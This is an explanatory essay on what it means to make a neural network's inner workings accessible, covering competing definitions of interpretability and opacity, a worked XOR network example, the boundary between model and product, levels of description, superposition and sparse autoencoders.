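# What It Means to Make a System's Inner Workings Accessible

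## What the phrase says and what it leaves open

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to understand why AI systems produce the outputs they do. Most current systems are neural networks. Developers train these networks on data instead of writing their rules by hand, and training produces millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose one by one. Many researchers define interpretability in similar words, as making the inner workings of a system accessible, or understandable, to people.

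*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, gives the goal as describing "the internals of a system in a way that is understandable to humans". An earlier survey by Biran and Cotton (2017), quoted in *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022), calls a system interpretable if a human can understand its operations, "either through introspection or through a produced explanation". *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a Georgetown University policy brief, describes the field as building tools that help a human operator understand a system's "outputs and inner workings". *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines interpretability as being able to understand, or at least approximate, a model's "inner workings" and to see how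 the model arrives at an output.

These four definitions differ over what people should come to understand. Biran and Cotton want people to understand a system's operations, and they accept a produced explanation as a way to do so, even though that explanation might never mention an internal part. Rudner and Toner include outputs as well as inner workings, so a tool that helps explain a single decision qualifies. Gambhir and colleagues mean a mathematical function with fixed parameters, together with the procedure that fixed them. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) has the broadest scope, because it treats the training data, the interface and the documentation as parts of a machine learning system, along with the model.

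Researchers disagree just as much about what counts as success. Gilpin and colleagues want a description simple enough for a person to follow, in a vocabulary that means something to that person, so the same description can succeed with one reader and fail with another. Gambhir and colleagues assign much of this to "explainability", which includes connecting a model to what a physicist already knows. They use "interpretability" for the model's form, so Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whatever value the gravitational constant takes. Tomsett and colleagues define "transparency" as the degree to which a system provides information about its internal workings, and "interpretability" as the degree to which somebody takes in that information and can use it. By these definitions, a company could achieve full transparency by publishing everything about a model, yet the model would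 have no interpretability if nobody could understand or use what was published.

One response is to use several definitions. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for unifying explanation methods, separates what an analyst can inspect from what a recipient can understand. It defines five capacities: the interpretability of data, of a model, and of an explanation; the explainability of a result; and "post-hoc" interpretability, which comes from applying further analysis to a trained model. None of the five guarantees that an account is true to the model. Gambhir and colleagues acknowledge that whether their definitions are good ones remains an open question.

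### How a network computes

A neural network performs simple calculations in successive layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its activation. A common choice of function is max(0, z), which turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The network uses the same weights and biases for every input, but its activations vary. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

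During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, points out that the training examples specify what the output layer must produce but not what any hidden layer should do. A developer can therefore know exactly what task a network performs and have no idea how.

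The chapter works through a network small enough to check by hand. Its task is "exclusive or", XOR for short: given two inputs that are each 0 or 1, output 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and otherwise 0. A plain weighted sum of the inputs cannot do this. When x1 is 0, the output has to rise as x2 goes from 0 to 1; when x1 is 1, the output has to fall; and one fixed weight on x2 cannot do both. The best a linear model can manage, measured by squared error, is to output 0.5 every time. Two hidden units solve the problem:

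h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With both inputs at 0, every activation is 0. With one input on, the sum is 1, so h1 is 1, h2 is max(0, 1 − 1) = 0, and the output is 1. With both on, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1. Since h2 has an output weight of −2, the output is 2 − 2 = 0. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical hidden activations, so which input was on can't be recovered from the hidden layer or the output. The network is defined by nine numbers: four input weights, all equal to 1, two hidden biases (0 and −1), two output weights (1 and −2), and an output bias of 0.

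Researchers can also intervene on a network by changing a value inside it and watching what happens to the output. If the input is (1, 1) but h2 is held at 0, the output is 2 instead of 0. If the input is (0, 1) and h2 is forced up to 1, the output drops from 1 to −1. So h2 does the cancelling. The formula already makes that plain here, but nobody can take in a formula with billions of terms, so in a large network researchers have to find out by experiment. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) argue in *Mechanistic?* that being able to intervene this way is why researchers can study neural networks with a rigour the human brain does not permit.

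The example makes the method look better than it is in two ways. First, the solution was written by hand, and the textbook notes that training would usually not produce such clean whole numbers, because other, equivalent solutions exist and the starting values affect which one training reaches. Second, the example is very small. ResNet, which Gilpin and colleagues use as their example, was a popular image classifier at the time and is small by present standards. It has about fifty million parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify a single picture, which would take a person more than three hundred years at one operation a second.

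### Why a readable system still counts as a black box

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) begin by calling deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, a famously black-box method. A few pages later they write that "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," since researchers can record every weight and activation at every step of training. Much of the field uses both descriptions.

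"Black box" has two meanings. It can mean a system whose internals the user cannot access, as when Gambhir and colleagues class common language models as proprietary black boxes. Publishing the weights would solve that problem. It can also mean a system whose behavior people cannot explain even with full access. Developers already have the weights, yet Zednik (2019) observes in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that they are often the first to ask for further explanations, whether to show that a system does what it should or to improve it when it does not. Rudner and Toner think the term is not quite right, because researchers understand the mathematical operations and can easily look at the parameter values, but cannot connect millions of those values to a question such as why the model mistook a cat for a dog.

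Gilpin and colleagues contrast interpretability with completeness, which means describing a system's operation accurately. They note that a perfectly complete explanation of a self-contained program such as a neural network is always available, since one can reveal all its operations and parameters. "Accessible" must therefore mean more than open to inspection. Otherwise, every model with downloadable weights would already be as interpretable as possible, and researchers who study such models would have nothing left to explain.

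Researchers differ on what is missing. Simon and colleagues hold that the central obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity, because the ingredients of learning interact in too many ways at once. Beisbart and Räz instead emphasise that even scientists who know all the parameters cannot easily map the activity of the neurons onto features that people recognise in the data.

### Opaque to whom, and in what respect

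A definition from the philosophy of science covers both diagnoses. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) discusses scientific simulations, whose computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow. He calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t just when X does not know, at t, every epistemically relevant element of it. If X's nature makes such knowledge impossible, the process is *essentially* opaque to X. Zednik applies the definition to machine learning and reads that impossibility as a practical one that depends on time, money and computing power, so better tools can reduce it. On this definition, complexity is one way a process becomes opaque, and the contrast Simon and colleagues draw between complexity and opacity is mostly a matter of terminology.

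Opacity is therefore always relative to a person and a time. A network can be opaque to a loan applicant and much less opaque to the engineer who built it. Opacity also depends on which elements are relevant, but Humphreys says little about relevance except that it varies with the kind of process. He notes that one reader of a mathematical proof needs a step that another finds too trivial to keep. Zednik adds that an element is relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another element or the output. Many things meet this criterion, including the magnetisation of hardware registers, strings of binary digits, and the goal that such a string represents. Zednik considers explanations that cite any of these equally legitimate, though not equally useful to everybody.

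Whether the XOR network is opaque depends on which elements count as relevant. If they are the nine numbers, the network is transparent to anyone who can add. If the relevant element is the fact that h2 is above zero only when both inputs are on, the network may be opaque even to someone who has memorised all nine numbers, because they may never have noticed that fact. If it is the electrical state of the chip that runs the calculation, the network is opaque to nearly everyone, including its designers.

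It is also unclear what "know" requires. A developer who has the weights can look up any of them, and in that thin sense knows them all. Humphreys asks for more than this. He counts simulations as opaque because no human can examine and justify every step. Yet examining every step might not be enough either, however quickly someone could do it. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagines a computer that follows each molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a "mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asks how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

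The phrase leaves open what counts as an inner working and what counts as access. An inner working could be a weight, an activation, a group of parts that do a job together, perhaps something like a goal, or perhaps something outside the trained network. Access could mean that the recipient (whoever is meant to gain the understanding) can look up a number, follow the calculation, predict the output for a new input, or repair a fault. An engineer might be able to do some of these but not others, so naming the recipient is not enough to define access.

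How we define a system's inner workings limits how we can define access, and vice versa. If the inner workings are a network's fifty million weights, access can only mean something as undemanding as looking them up. Anyone who wants more than that has to describe the network in fewer, larger pieces and justify the choice of pieces. Gilpin and colleagues meet the same constraint in practice, finding it hard to make an explanation both complete and interpretable.

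### Several ideas under one name

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) asked why so many papers called their models interpretable without defining the term. The literature suggested that the term was ill-defined, and he concluded that interpretability is "several distinct ideas". His main distinction is between transparency and post hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how a model works, and can apply to the whole model, its parts or its training algorithm. Post hoc explanation can be informative without showing how the model works. His example is people, who give reasons for their decisions in words while their brains remain black boxes.

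More specialised vocabulary has fared no better. In 2020 Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" to set the study of circuits, connected groups of parts that carry out a task, apart from methods that highlight the important pixels in an image. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four senses of the term in use:

1. In the narrow technical sense, it is research that discovers causal mechanisms leading from input to output through a network's intermediate representations.
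2. In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a model's internals, with or without causal evidence.
3. In the narrow cultural sense, it is whatever comes out of the mechanistic interpretability community, which grew up around researchers concerned with AI safety.
4. In the broad cultural sense, it is any interpretability research on AI, and on language models above all.

Their example of the first sense is the induction head. Given the text ABABA, a language model can predict B using some components that search for an earlier A and others that attend to what followed it. Some researchers now want a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads don't meet that standard because they don't explain how the model identifies the repeating pattern. The third sense describes who wrote a paper, regardless of its methods, so a reader who sees "mechanistic" in a title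 cannot infer that the paper includes even one intervention.

Two years later Simon and colleagues report that the community "does not yet share a formal definition" of a mechanistic description. They find three working assumptions instead: that activations encode the variables of an internal computation, known as features; that successive layers combine these features in circuits; and that the circuits together implement algorithms which admit "some level of human-understandable description". The first two are hypotheses about what the inner workings are, while the third concerns access but doesn't specify what level of description is meant or who should be able to understand it. They also list the formal definition of a feature as an open problem.

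## What counts as the system, and how far inside it to look

Before examining any part of a system, anyone describing its inner workings has to decide where the system ends and at what level to describe it. The level can range from the electrical state of a chip up to the purpose the system serves. People often make both choices without noticing, and then argue about explanations when they are describing different things.

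### The model and the product around it

A chatbot or coding assistant contains at least one trained network and usually other parts too. One is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer puts ahead of the user's message. Others may include software that fetches documents and adds them to the input, tools such as web search, and filters that check inputs and outputs.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and finds that existing definitions often leave the line between "model" and "system" unclear. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters plus the architecture that specifies how to apply them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface with the outside world, and the configuration that connects them. Under these definitions, the common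 elements divide as follows:

| Element | Part of the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases | Yes | Training sets them, and they usually stay fixed afterwards |
| Adapters (small trained add-ons that adjust a model) | Yes | They contain trained parameters and do nothing on their own |
| Activations | No | They are temporary results of one calculation |
| System prompt | No | It is an input, even if the product stores it |
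| Documents for retrieval | No | They are data that the system consults while running |
| Input and output filters | Sometimes | Some contain trained parameters, others only written rules |

Sun and colleagues wrote these definitions to help regulators decide who is responsible for what, and the definitions suit that purpose better than they suit interpretability. In the XOR network, the model would include the nine numbers but not the values of h1 and h2 for a particular input. A researcher has to look at those values to find out that h2 does the cancelling, so an account of a network has to include the values it computes as well as the numbers it stores.

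The choice of boundary can also determine who is blamed. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that the model could already write such text and that their app merely exposed the ability. The court looked instead at how they had changed the system prompt, configured the safety constraints and designed the interaction. The two explanations could both be true, since the model's abilities explain why the app could produce explicit text and the app's design explains why it did so routinely.

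### A fault outside the weights

In March and April 2026, programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had become forgetful and less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to three changes to the product. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. It had added code meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning once after a session had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. It had also added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of the model's messages. The model's weights did not change, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes.

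A complete and correct account of the weights would not have revealed any of these changes. In the case of the bug, the model was the same, but other software had deleted the reasons for its earlier steps from the conversation it was working from.

To find the effect of the prompt, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from it and measured performance without them. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. This is the same kind of intervention as holding h2 at 0, except that the part removed is a sentence. xAI did something similar in July 2025, after its chatbot Grok posted replies that the company called undesired. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), xAI identified three lines of the instructions as the cause, including one about not being afraid to offend people.

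The cause can lie even further out. In another statement that Willison quotes, xAI explained that Grok 4 had no surname, so when asked for one it searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI couldn't remove the meme from the web, but it changed how the system handled such questions by rewriting the prompt. A system has no natural outer limit in cases like this, but a sensible boundary includes at least whatever the people responsible could have changed to prevent the failure.

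The wider boundary doesn't make the narrower one redundant, though. Removing a word limit from a prompt can show that the limit made the coding worse, but finding out how would mean looking inside the model.

Products that combine several models are even harder to explain. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, argue that explaining each component doesn't explain the whole system. They imagine an investigator who has a map of the pixels that influenced one component, a list of the words that another weighted most heavily, and a log of the tools the system used. There is no common unit for comparing these. The error may also have begun several steps before it became visible. A misread image could limit the reasoning two steps later and lead to a bad choice of tool two steps after that, with no visible failure until the end.

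Zhu and colleagues also explain why SHAP, a popular technique for dividing credit among a model's inputs, fails on a system's components. SHAP compares results with and without each item, across every combination of the others. But planning needs perception's output, so most combinations of components make no sense. Suppose a system succeeds only when perception, planning and tool use are all present. Only one of the eight combinations succeeds, and SHAP gives each component a third of the credit, even if one of them causes nearly all the failures.

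They also claim that some failures of a whole system cannot be reduced to explanations of its parts. They argue for this from imagined cases, and the Claude Code episode suggests otherwise. The bug arose where three pieces of software interacted, and engineers needed more than a week to find it, but it was a specific fault in a specific place. It is much safer to claim only that an explanation has to cover both the components and what they pass to one another.

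### Whether training belongs inside

Training normally ends before anyone uses the system, so it may not count as one of the system's inner workings. Sun and colleagues include the training data in the scope of the model because the data shape the weights. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, instead separate the study of internal mechanisms from research that attributes behaviour to the training data. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, seek to explain the structure that emerges through training rather than the architecture that programmers specify beforehand.

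The XOR network is a reason to leave training out of the system. Its nine numbers come from a textbook rather than from training, but if training had produced the same nine, the network would turn (1, 1) into 0 by the same steps. How it computes therefore doesn't depend on its history, although why it has those numbers and not others does.

People who want to repair a system often need to know its history as well. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* discusses an image classifier that Google researchers studied by generating pictures of what it associated with each label. The pictures for "dumbbell" had arms attached. The researchers suspected that every dumbbell in the training pictures had somebody lifting it, which suggests retraining the network with pictures of dumbbells that nobody is holding. The association between arms and dumbbells is part of the network's inner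 workings, and the training pictures are its probable cause. This distinction between workings and history doesn't hold for a system that goes on learning while people use it, since its weights may change between one output and the next.

### Marr's three levels

Once researchers have chosen a boundary, they can describe what lies inside it in several ways. The vision scientist David Marr proposed three levels for describing anything that processes information. A *computational* description covers what the system does and why. An *algorithmic* description gives the steps and the data structures. An *implementation* description gives the parts that carry out those steps.

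Vilas and colleagues apply this scheme to a language model that recalls facts. The task is to fill in the missing item in an incomplete fact, such as (France, capital, blank). One candidate algorithm raises the scores of words associated with France, words associated with capitals, and words associated with the two together, then combines the scores and picks the highest-scoring word. Below the algorithm, they add a level for the basic operations that make it up. Here the operation is a kind of lookup, in which a pattern that matches a stored "key" retrieves an associated "value". At the implementation level, they ask which layers of the network perform the lookup.

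A description at one level does not settle the description at the next. The XOR network does its task by counting the inputs and subtracting 2 if both are on. Another network could do the same task by taking differences:

y = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1)

This gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four inputs, just as the original does, but it never counts anything.

Vilas and colleagues use "implementation" for the layers of a network. Those layers are software running on chips, so two people who both want to explain the implementation may be trying to explain different things.

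### A rule, a map or a record

Creel separates the code from the hardware. She distinguishes three forms of transparency and notes that the first and third resemble Marr's algorithmic and implementation levels.

*Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Her example of a program without it is a climate model. Programmers build one by joining smaller models of the oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation, and they patch it wherever it fails to run properly, with fixes that have no basis in climate theory. The model can then appear to follow a tidy algorithm while the patches change what it actually does. An explanation at this level must give a rule that turns inputs into outputs and accounts for the patches. One can test the rule by predicting outputs for inputs that were not used to derive it.

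*Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, computed the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and comparing the results exposed coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. They knew the algorithm but not how each package implemented it. A structural explanation must map the algorithm to the parts that carry it out. In the XOR network, h1 counts the inputs, h2 registers that both are on, and the output weight of −2 does the subtraction. Interventions can test this map, as holding h2 at 0 did. Vilas and colleagues complain that many studies find a part that affects the output but don't identify the operation it performs, which leaves the map incomplete.

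*Run transparency* is knowing what happened in a single run of a program, with particular data on a particular machine. Creel's example is a telescope that a balloon carries high into the atmosphere. Cosmic rays there can flip bits in the telescope's electronics and corrupt the data, and nobody could find such an error by reading the program.

Language models have faults of this kind too. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and other software picks one of the most likely. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. On one type of chip, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chip handled together). The same code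 worked correctly on ordinary processors, and an earlier fix for a different problem had hidden the fault for months.

To explain one bad output of this sort, an engineer needs a record of the input, the hardware, the software version, and what else the chip was doing during the run. That record can be hard to get. The fault came and went depending on whether debugging tools were on, so trying to record a run could change its output. Anthropic's privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen the problem.

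### Can each form be had without the others?

Creel argues that a person can have each of the three without the others. A programmer who calls a ready-made function for integration may know the algorithm but not how the function performs it. Conversely, anyone can break a program into lines or modules without learning what algorithm they form. She also cites LIME, a technique that fits a simple formula to a classifier's outputs around one case. For a medical system, it might show that sneezing, headache and no fatigue led to a diagnosis of flu. Creel counts this as partial functional transparency without the other two.

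Her case is stronger in some directions than in others. She defines structural transparency as knowing how the code realises the algorithm, which seems hard to know without knowing the algorithm itself. People can have a list of the parts without that knowledge, but she regards such a list as only a partial form of structural transparency. LIME is also doubtful support for her case, because a rule that matches the outputs near one case falls well short of the algorithm. Creel concedes that the original classifier never builds the simple formula that LIME reports, and Kästner and Crook object that the technique cannot show how the system will behave in new contexts.

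Vilas and colleagues emphasise that the levels constrain each other. For example, an account of what a network computes must be wrong if a network with that architecture could not compute it. This is compatible with Creel's view, because a constraint can rule out some answers without supplying the right one.

Creel argues partly against Humphreys, who in a 2004 book imagined slowing a computation down until a human could examine each step, and held that the process would then become transparent. Creel replies that a programmer can understand a trivial calculation afterwards from the code and the logs, even though it runs too fast to follow, so speed is not the obstacle. The size of a program is an obstacle, because checking every step of a long one could take more than a lifetime. Even a person who finished would not know how the steps combine to carry out the algorithm, or how much each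 contributed to the result.

Tracing one case is not enough either. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take an input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Creel points out that the one path a person traces might end immediately in an error message. Tracing every path would be better, but the possible inputs may be endless, and a person would need a map of the program to know that they hadn't missed a path.

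This objection succeeds against the 2004 account but has less force against Humphreys's later definition, which is based on the relevant elements of a process. Greif stresses in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that relevance depends partly on a person's interests. For someone who wants the algorithm, it is a relevant element that tracing the steps has not supplied. Creel treats the two definitions as equivalent because Humphreys continued to describe transparency as stepping through a process.

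Greif also distinguishes opacity about how a model operates from opacity about what it represents. Someone could have the rule, the map and a record of every run for the XOR network without knowing that x1 and x2 represent the two switches on a staircase and y represents the lamp.

### Inner workings and outward behaviour

Vilas and colleagues call their subject "inner interpretability", and many researchers contrast looking inside a network with studying its behaviour. The contrast is justified because, if several algorithms can do the same task, success at the task does not show which one a network uses.

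Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not led anyone to expect this. Highlighting the label as the important part of the picture would not have explained why it outweighed the fruit. Researchers who looked inside the network found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict in other images.

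Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reply that the contrast is "at best, misleading". Even an intervention on an internal part relies on behaviour, because researchers judge it by the output. They also learn what needs explaining by observing behaviour, such as CLIP's mistake with the apple, which then served as a clue to its neurons. Carefully chosen inputs can also help identify a mechanism, because different algorithms tend to fail on different inputs.

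The two XOR networks, for example, agree on all four ordinary inputs, but given (0.5, 0.5) the counting network outputs 1 and the differencing network outputs 0. That input is enough to tell them apart without looking inside either, but only because someone had already written down both candidates and calculated where they differ. Similarly, the cosmologists discovered errors inside their software by comparing its outputs, and then had to go into the code to correct them.

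Vilas and colleagues could accept most of this. Their method begins with a careful description of behaviour, and they ask for experiments that test when an ability fails. The dispute is over whether behavioural evidence is enough, and Williams and colleagues don't say that it is.

Williams and colleagues also argue that a part of one mechanism can itself be a mechanism with its own parts. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a single event in a brain circuit, or explain the firing by describing how channels in the neuron's membrane open and close. They conclude that researchers should stop looking for the one true way to divide up a network, and should judge each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

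A division can fail all of those tests. For example, someone who said that h1 does the cancelling in the XOR network would predict that forcing h1 to 0 raises the output for (1, 1), but the output falls from 0 to −2. What people want to know affects which level they choose, but not whether their description at that level is correct.

Whether something counts as an inner working also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. The model in Claude Code writes out its reasoning, and a researcher studying only the model would class that text as behaviour because it is an output. The product stores the text and feeds it back to the model on the next turn, so for a researcher studying the product, it is an inner working. Deleting it left the assistant without a record of why it had done things.

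## Which parts to describe: weights, neurons, directions or circuits

Anyone explaining how a single trained network computes has to choose which parts to describe. Weights and neurons (the usual name for hidden units) are built into the network. Researchers have defined two more kinds of parts, circuits and *directions*. A direction is a weighted combination of activations, treated as one quantity.

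### Two descriptions of the XOR network

In the XOR network the obvious parts are the two neurons: h1, which counts the inputs that are on, and h2, which computes the logical operation AND. In these terms:

y = count − 2·AND

Nobody has to describe the hidden layer one neuron at a time, though. Take the directions u = h1 − h2 and v = h2. Then u is 0 when both inputs are off and 1 otherwise, which is OR, while v is still AND. Since h1 = u + v, the output h1 − 2·h2 becomes:

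y = OR − AND

Both descriptions are exact, and anyone who knows the values in one can calculate the values in the other. But setting AND to 0 gives a different output in each. For the input (1, 1), h1 is 2 and h2 is 1. In the first description, setting AND to 0 leaves the count at 2, so the output is 2. In the second, it leaves OR at 1. Because h1 = u + v, h1 then drops from 2 to 1 as h2 drops to 0, and the output is 1. So how much AND contributes depends on what else is held fixed.

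The first intervention puts the network in a state it never otherwise reaches, because no input can produce a hidden layer with h1 at 2 and h2 at 0. The second leaves the network in the state that (0, 1) normally produces. So the fact that h2 is a component of the network, while no unit computes OR, is not a good reason to treat only the first intervention as real.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

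Most language models are transformers, networks in which each layer has two kinds of block. Attention blocks move information between words, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks process each word's information separately, using a hidden layer much like the one in the XOR network. Both add their results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which later layers use as input. In work on language models, "neuron" usually means a unit in the hidden layer of an MLP block.

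The standard way to find out what a neuron stands for is to run many inputs through the network and look for what the ones that activate the neuron most strongly have in common. Often researchers found nothing. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 study of vision models in which Szegedy and colleagues found single neurons no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. In the best-known case, described in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a neuron in an image model responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

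*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed the explanation that most of the field adopted for how a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. If each neuron stood for one concept, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts. In superposition, each concept has its own direction and the directions share neurons, so the network can represent more.

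Two neurons can represent five concepts in superposition. On a plane whose axes are the two activations, each concept is an arrow of length 1 from the origin, and neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart. When only one concept is present, measuring along its own arrow gives 1, and measuring along either neighbouring arrow gives about 0.31. The network can remove that false signal by subtracting 0.31 and turning negative results into 0. But if both neighbours of an arrow are active, their false signals add up to about 0.62, and about 0.31 remains after the subtraction. Superposition therefore works only if most concepts are absent most of the time.

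A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. When the XOR network is described in terms of OR and AND, h1 equals OR plus AND, so it mixes two features. But the network has two neurons, enough to give each feature its own. Whether h1 is polysemantic also depends on the description, since it can be described as doing one thing, counting the inputs that are 1.

The word "feature" also causes confusion because, as Williams and colleagues point out, researchers use it both for something inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Using "feature" only for the internal thing and "content" for what it represents is clearer, and lets researchers ask separately which contents a model represents and whether their vehicles are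 neurons or directions.

### Sparse autoencoders and what they reward

If a network does use superposition, someone has to find its directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes a list of activations, a, and turns it into a longer list of feature values, f, none of them negative. From f it then builds a reconstruction, â, of the original list by adding up one fixed direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's value. Training minimises

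|a − â|² + λ·(f1 + f2 + … + fm)

where m is the number of features. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises large totals and so favours explaining each input with few active features, and λ sets how much that matters. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the feature values and lengthen the directions to compensate.

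The result is a dictionary of m directions and, for each input, a short list of the active ones. Researchers label the directions by looking at what activates them, and check some by intervention. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when Anthropic's researchers boosted a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude mentioned the bridge in its answers even when it was irrelevant.

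Consider what this objective would favour in the XOR network, given a dictionary of two directions. Both earlier descriptions reconstruct the hidden layer perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty separates them, and a third description beats both. Its features are "exactly one input is on", which is h1 − 2·h2, and AND, which is h2 as before. For the input (1, 1) the three compare as follows:

| Features | Formula for the output | Sparsity penalty, divided by λ | Output with AND set to 0 |
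|---|---|---|---|
| count, AND | count − 2·AND | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 |
| OR, AND | OR − AND | 1 + 1.41 = 2.41 | 1 |
| exactly one, AND | exactly one | 0 + 2.24 = 2.24 | 0 |

The penalties differ because AND accounts for a different share of the hidden layer in each row. In the first row it accounts for h2 alone. In the second it accounts for h2 and half of h1, a pattern of length √2 (about 1.41). In the third it accounts for the whole hidden layer, a pattern of length √5 (about 2.24).

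The third description is the sparsest, since no ordinary input activates more than one feature, but it is a strange account of how the network works. The AND feature has no effect on the output, even though h2 is the neuron that does the cancelling, and the feature that determines the output is the answer itself. This happens because the objective rewards reconstructing activations from few features and has no term for what later layers do with them. A two-neuron example can't show how often this matters in a large model, but it does show that a sparse description need not reflect the mechanism.

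Researchers also have to choose the dictionary size, m, and a bigger dictionary tends to split one feature into several narrower ones. Williams and colleagues note that researchers have no principled basis for choosing among the resulting dictionaries. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite Leask and colleagues (2025) for the conclusion that sparse autoencoder features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts less formally that different teams mapped the same model and got different maps, and that a feature seeming to mean "God" might also activate on vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

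Hu and colleagues report a 2026 finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that individual features may be unstable across independently trained autoencoders while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. A subspace is everything that a set of directions can produce in combination. In the XOR network, all three descriptions span the same plane, with axes h1 and h2, and differ only in which directions they use within it. If large models are similar, researchers may be able to trust a claim that a group of directions holds the relevant information while doubting any claim about a single direction in the group.

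Some of what a network represents doesn't seem to fit on a single direction. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes days of the week and months of the year laid out in loops, and years along smooth curves. A loop needs at least two dimensions. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread think most of their work could adapt to such features with little change, so long as representations still behave linearly in the mathematical sense. That seems right for the tools, but someone reading a dictionary that lists one direction per entry might never notice the loop.

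### The return to neurons

Nick Cammarata, who worked on the 2020 paper that presented the cat-and-car neuron, helped build the case against neurons as the parts to describe. In October 2026 he withdrew much of that case. He now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its main examples and that a network's own neurons are mostly legible.

The argument starts with image models. Cammarata re-examined the cat-and-car neuron and concluded that it responds to V shapes, which pointed cat faces and angled car fronts share. He also retrained the original network, InceptionV1, with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%. When he trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, a single neuron in the small ones responded to many kinds of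 car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

This looks like feature splitting, except that the researcher chooses the size of an autoencoder's dictionary, while the number of neurons is a property of the network. Which cars share a neuron therefore doesn't depend on whether anyone is studying the network.

*Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an architectural change that raised the share of neurons with a quickly recognisable meaning from 35% to 60%, but may have hidden other features.

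In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each side a pole. Roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and about 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He thinks most of the apparent mixtures arise when a neuron branches out during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", where "i" and "y" are never adjacent. Another mostly responded to "pr" but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them.

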